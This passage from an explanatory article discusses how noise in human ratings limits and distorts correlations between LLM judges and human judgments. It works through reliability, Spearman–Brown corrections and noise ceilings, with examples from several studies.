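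In most fields, the match with human comments was a noisier measure than recovery of the rule. Its half-data reliability was 0.21 for press releases and 0.39 for code review, compared with 0.79 and 0.71 for recovery. Collecting more human labels would therefore help more than making additional attempts to recover the rule.

#### Which criteria the correlations include

The choice of criteria matters more than the correction in some fields. For peer review, mathematics and humor, the researchers decided after seeing the data to keep only criteria on which the model's labels matched the human comments at least a little better than chance (an average AUROC of 0.55 or more).

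| Field | Criteria kept | Observed correlation | All criteria | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 21 | 0.50 | 42 | 0.38 |
| Mathematics | 14 | 0.35 | 46 | 0.03 |
| Humor | 21 | 0.34 | 106 | 0.13 |

A reason to leave out the other criteria is that if labels match the comments no better than chance, differences in AUROC between prompt versions may be pure noise, and no correlation could appear. Spangher and colleagues therefore present their results as describing only criteria that the model can measure. But a researcher with a new criterion and no human labels, who would benefit most from the method, can't know whether the model can measure that criterion. For mathematics, the observed correlation over all criteria is so close to zero that correcting it with the reliabilities in this study would bring it only to about 0.05.

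Many of the "no" labels taken from human comments are also wrong, because reviewers don't mention every criterion that applies. Spangher and colleagues had a stronger model read a sample of texts in full and relabel them. If errors in the comments were hiding a strong link, better labels should have revealed it. Across versions of a prompt, the correlation between recovery and the match with the new labels ranged only from −0.08 to 0.13. They call the test underpowered, since only a few criteria had enough confident labels. Still, the test did not confirm the higher corrected correlations, which remain predictions.

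### Workers' ratings of AI answers

Lyu and Thompson used a survey in which American workers rated AI responses to tasks from occupations they had experience in. The scale ran from 1 to 9, and a 7 meant the response was just good enough to use without edits. The researchers compared 4,501 of these ratings with scores from 33 LLM judge setups, some of which used the same model with different prompts or settings.

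Many uses of such data rely on occupation averages, for example to estimate where AI does acceptable work. To test the reliability of the workers' averages, Lyu and Thompson randomly split the workers in each occupation into two groups. Over 200 splits, the median correlation between the two groups' averages across 237 occupations was only 0.049. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, this corresponds to a reliability of 0.093, which implies a noise ceiling of about 0.30.

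One judge, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B trained on the survey's ratings, had a correlation of 0.25 with the workers' averages when it scored responses one at a time. Dividing that by the ceiling gives 0.83. It isn't safe to conclude that the judge is weak from the first figure or excellent from the second.

The reliability is too uncertain to determine the corrected correlation precisely. Lyu and Thompson report an interval from 0.010 to 0.087 for the correlation between half-samples, which gives corrected correlations from 1.80 down to 0.64. That interval seems too narrow to account for chance in which occupations were surveyed. If we treat each half as one replicate, the formula used earlier gives a standard error of about 0.12 for the reliability of 0.093. The true reliability could then be close to zero or as high as 0.32. A reliability of 0.32 would lower the corrected correlation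 to about 0.45.

#### Why 0.30 may not be a ceiling

Lyu and Thompson warn that the ceiling of 0.30 depends on classical assumptions and doesn't apply to every correlation between judges and workers. Their estimate mixes disagreement between workers with differences between the tasks that happened to be in the survey. They also point out that the estimate can't replace repeated ratings of the same response.

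The mixture matters because the judge scored the same responses as the workers. Suppose the AI happened to do badly on the few accounting tasks in the survey. Workers and judge would both give accounting a low average, and their correlation would rise. But if the two groups of workers had seen different tasks, an unusually poor set of responses would lower only one group's average, and the reliability estimate would count the difference as noise. The judge's correlation could then exceed 0.30 even if the arithmetic were correct. The effect of those poor responses is a shared error if the claim is about occupations as a whole, but it is part of what the judge should detect if the claim is about these particular responses.

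Averages for larger groups were more reliable. Those for the 21 job families with enough ratings had a reliability of 0.73, which gives a correlation ceiling of 0.85. A study of job families could correct a correlation for noise with less risk of an extreme result, but it would have only 21 data points.

The reliability of a single rating is unknown because only one worker rated each response. After calibration, the best judge's scores explained 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings, which is a correlation of 0.29. Correcting for noise in the ratings would raise this to 0.41 if their reliability were 0.5, or to 0.65 if it were 0.2. Collecting a second rating for a few hundred responses would narrow down the reliability.

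#### Results that noise can't explain

Some of the study's findings hold despite the noisy ratings. When the same trained judge scored several responses together, with examples in its prompt, its correlation with individual ratings rose from 0.21 to 0.26, but its correlation with occupation averages fell from 0.25 to 0.09. The workers' ratings are equally noisy in both cases, so correcting for that noise would multiply both occupation-level correlations by the same number, and the second would still be about a third of the first. The occupation-level correlation also fell in a separate set of tasks and workers, for which the researchers had fixed their criteria in advance.

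Noise can't account for the judges' low scores either. Random errors average out, but 29 of the 33 setups gave lower average scores than the workers did. Claude Opus 4.7's average was 3.2 points lower on the nine-point scale. It rated 3% of responses acceptable, compared with 61% for the workers and 98% for Llama-3.3-70B.

### When people disagree with one another

Researchers commonly ask whether an automated rater agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the answer depends heavily on how much people disagree. When many items had conflicting human labels, automated labels seemed to match the human majority as well as people matched each other, or better. As the share of items with consistent human labels grew, the automated labels fell well behind.

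Attenuation can produce this pattern even if the automated rater never changes. Suppose its scores are perfectly repeatable and have a true correlation of 0.5 with people's judgments. Five people rate each item, and a researcher compares the automated scores with the average of their ratings.

| Reliability of one person's rating | Correlation between two people | Correlation between the rater and the average of five people |
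|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.49 |

The automated rater appears slightly better than a person when the human ratings are noisy, but clearly much worse when they are consistent. Both people's errors affect the correlation between two people's ratings, whereas comparing the automated rater with averaged human ratings removes most of the human error.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend grouping items by how much people disagree about them and reporting results for each group. This shows whether a good overall figure depends on the items with conflicting labels. The correlations in different groups still aren't directly comparable, because the groups may differ in how much their true scores vary. Disagreement can also reflect real differences in attitudes or preferences rather than error. The average can hide these differences, so for such cases Elangovan and colleagues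 propose comparing the whole distribution of ratings.

In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) used two human benchmarks that avoid the unfair comparison. They collected 14,706 ratings of how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a given physical attribute, such as a defined jawline. They correlated the average human ratings of 316 attributes with ratings from 16 language models.

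One benchmark is the typical correlation between a single person's ratings and the average of everyone else's, and the other is the noise ceiling for the average of all the ratings. Each attribute had about 17 ratings per gender. If a single rating had a reliability of 0.3, a typical person would correlate at 0.51 with the others' average, while the ceiling would be 0.94. A model with a correlation of 0.70 would do better than a typical person but still miss much of what people agree on. A paper that reported only the first benchmark could describe that model as better than human.

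Researchers also have to calculate the ceiling separately for each kind of rating. People's ratings were most consistent for women, less consistent for men, and least consistent for non-binary people. The same correlation with human averages therefore represents a closer match for non-binary people than for women, because noisier human ratings leave less for a model to predict. Wan and colleagues also found that models often declined to rate non-binary people, and correcting for noise in the human ratings can't supply those missing scores.
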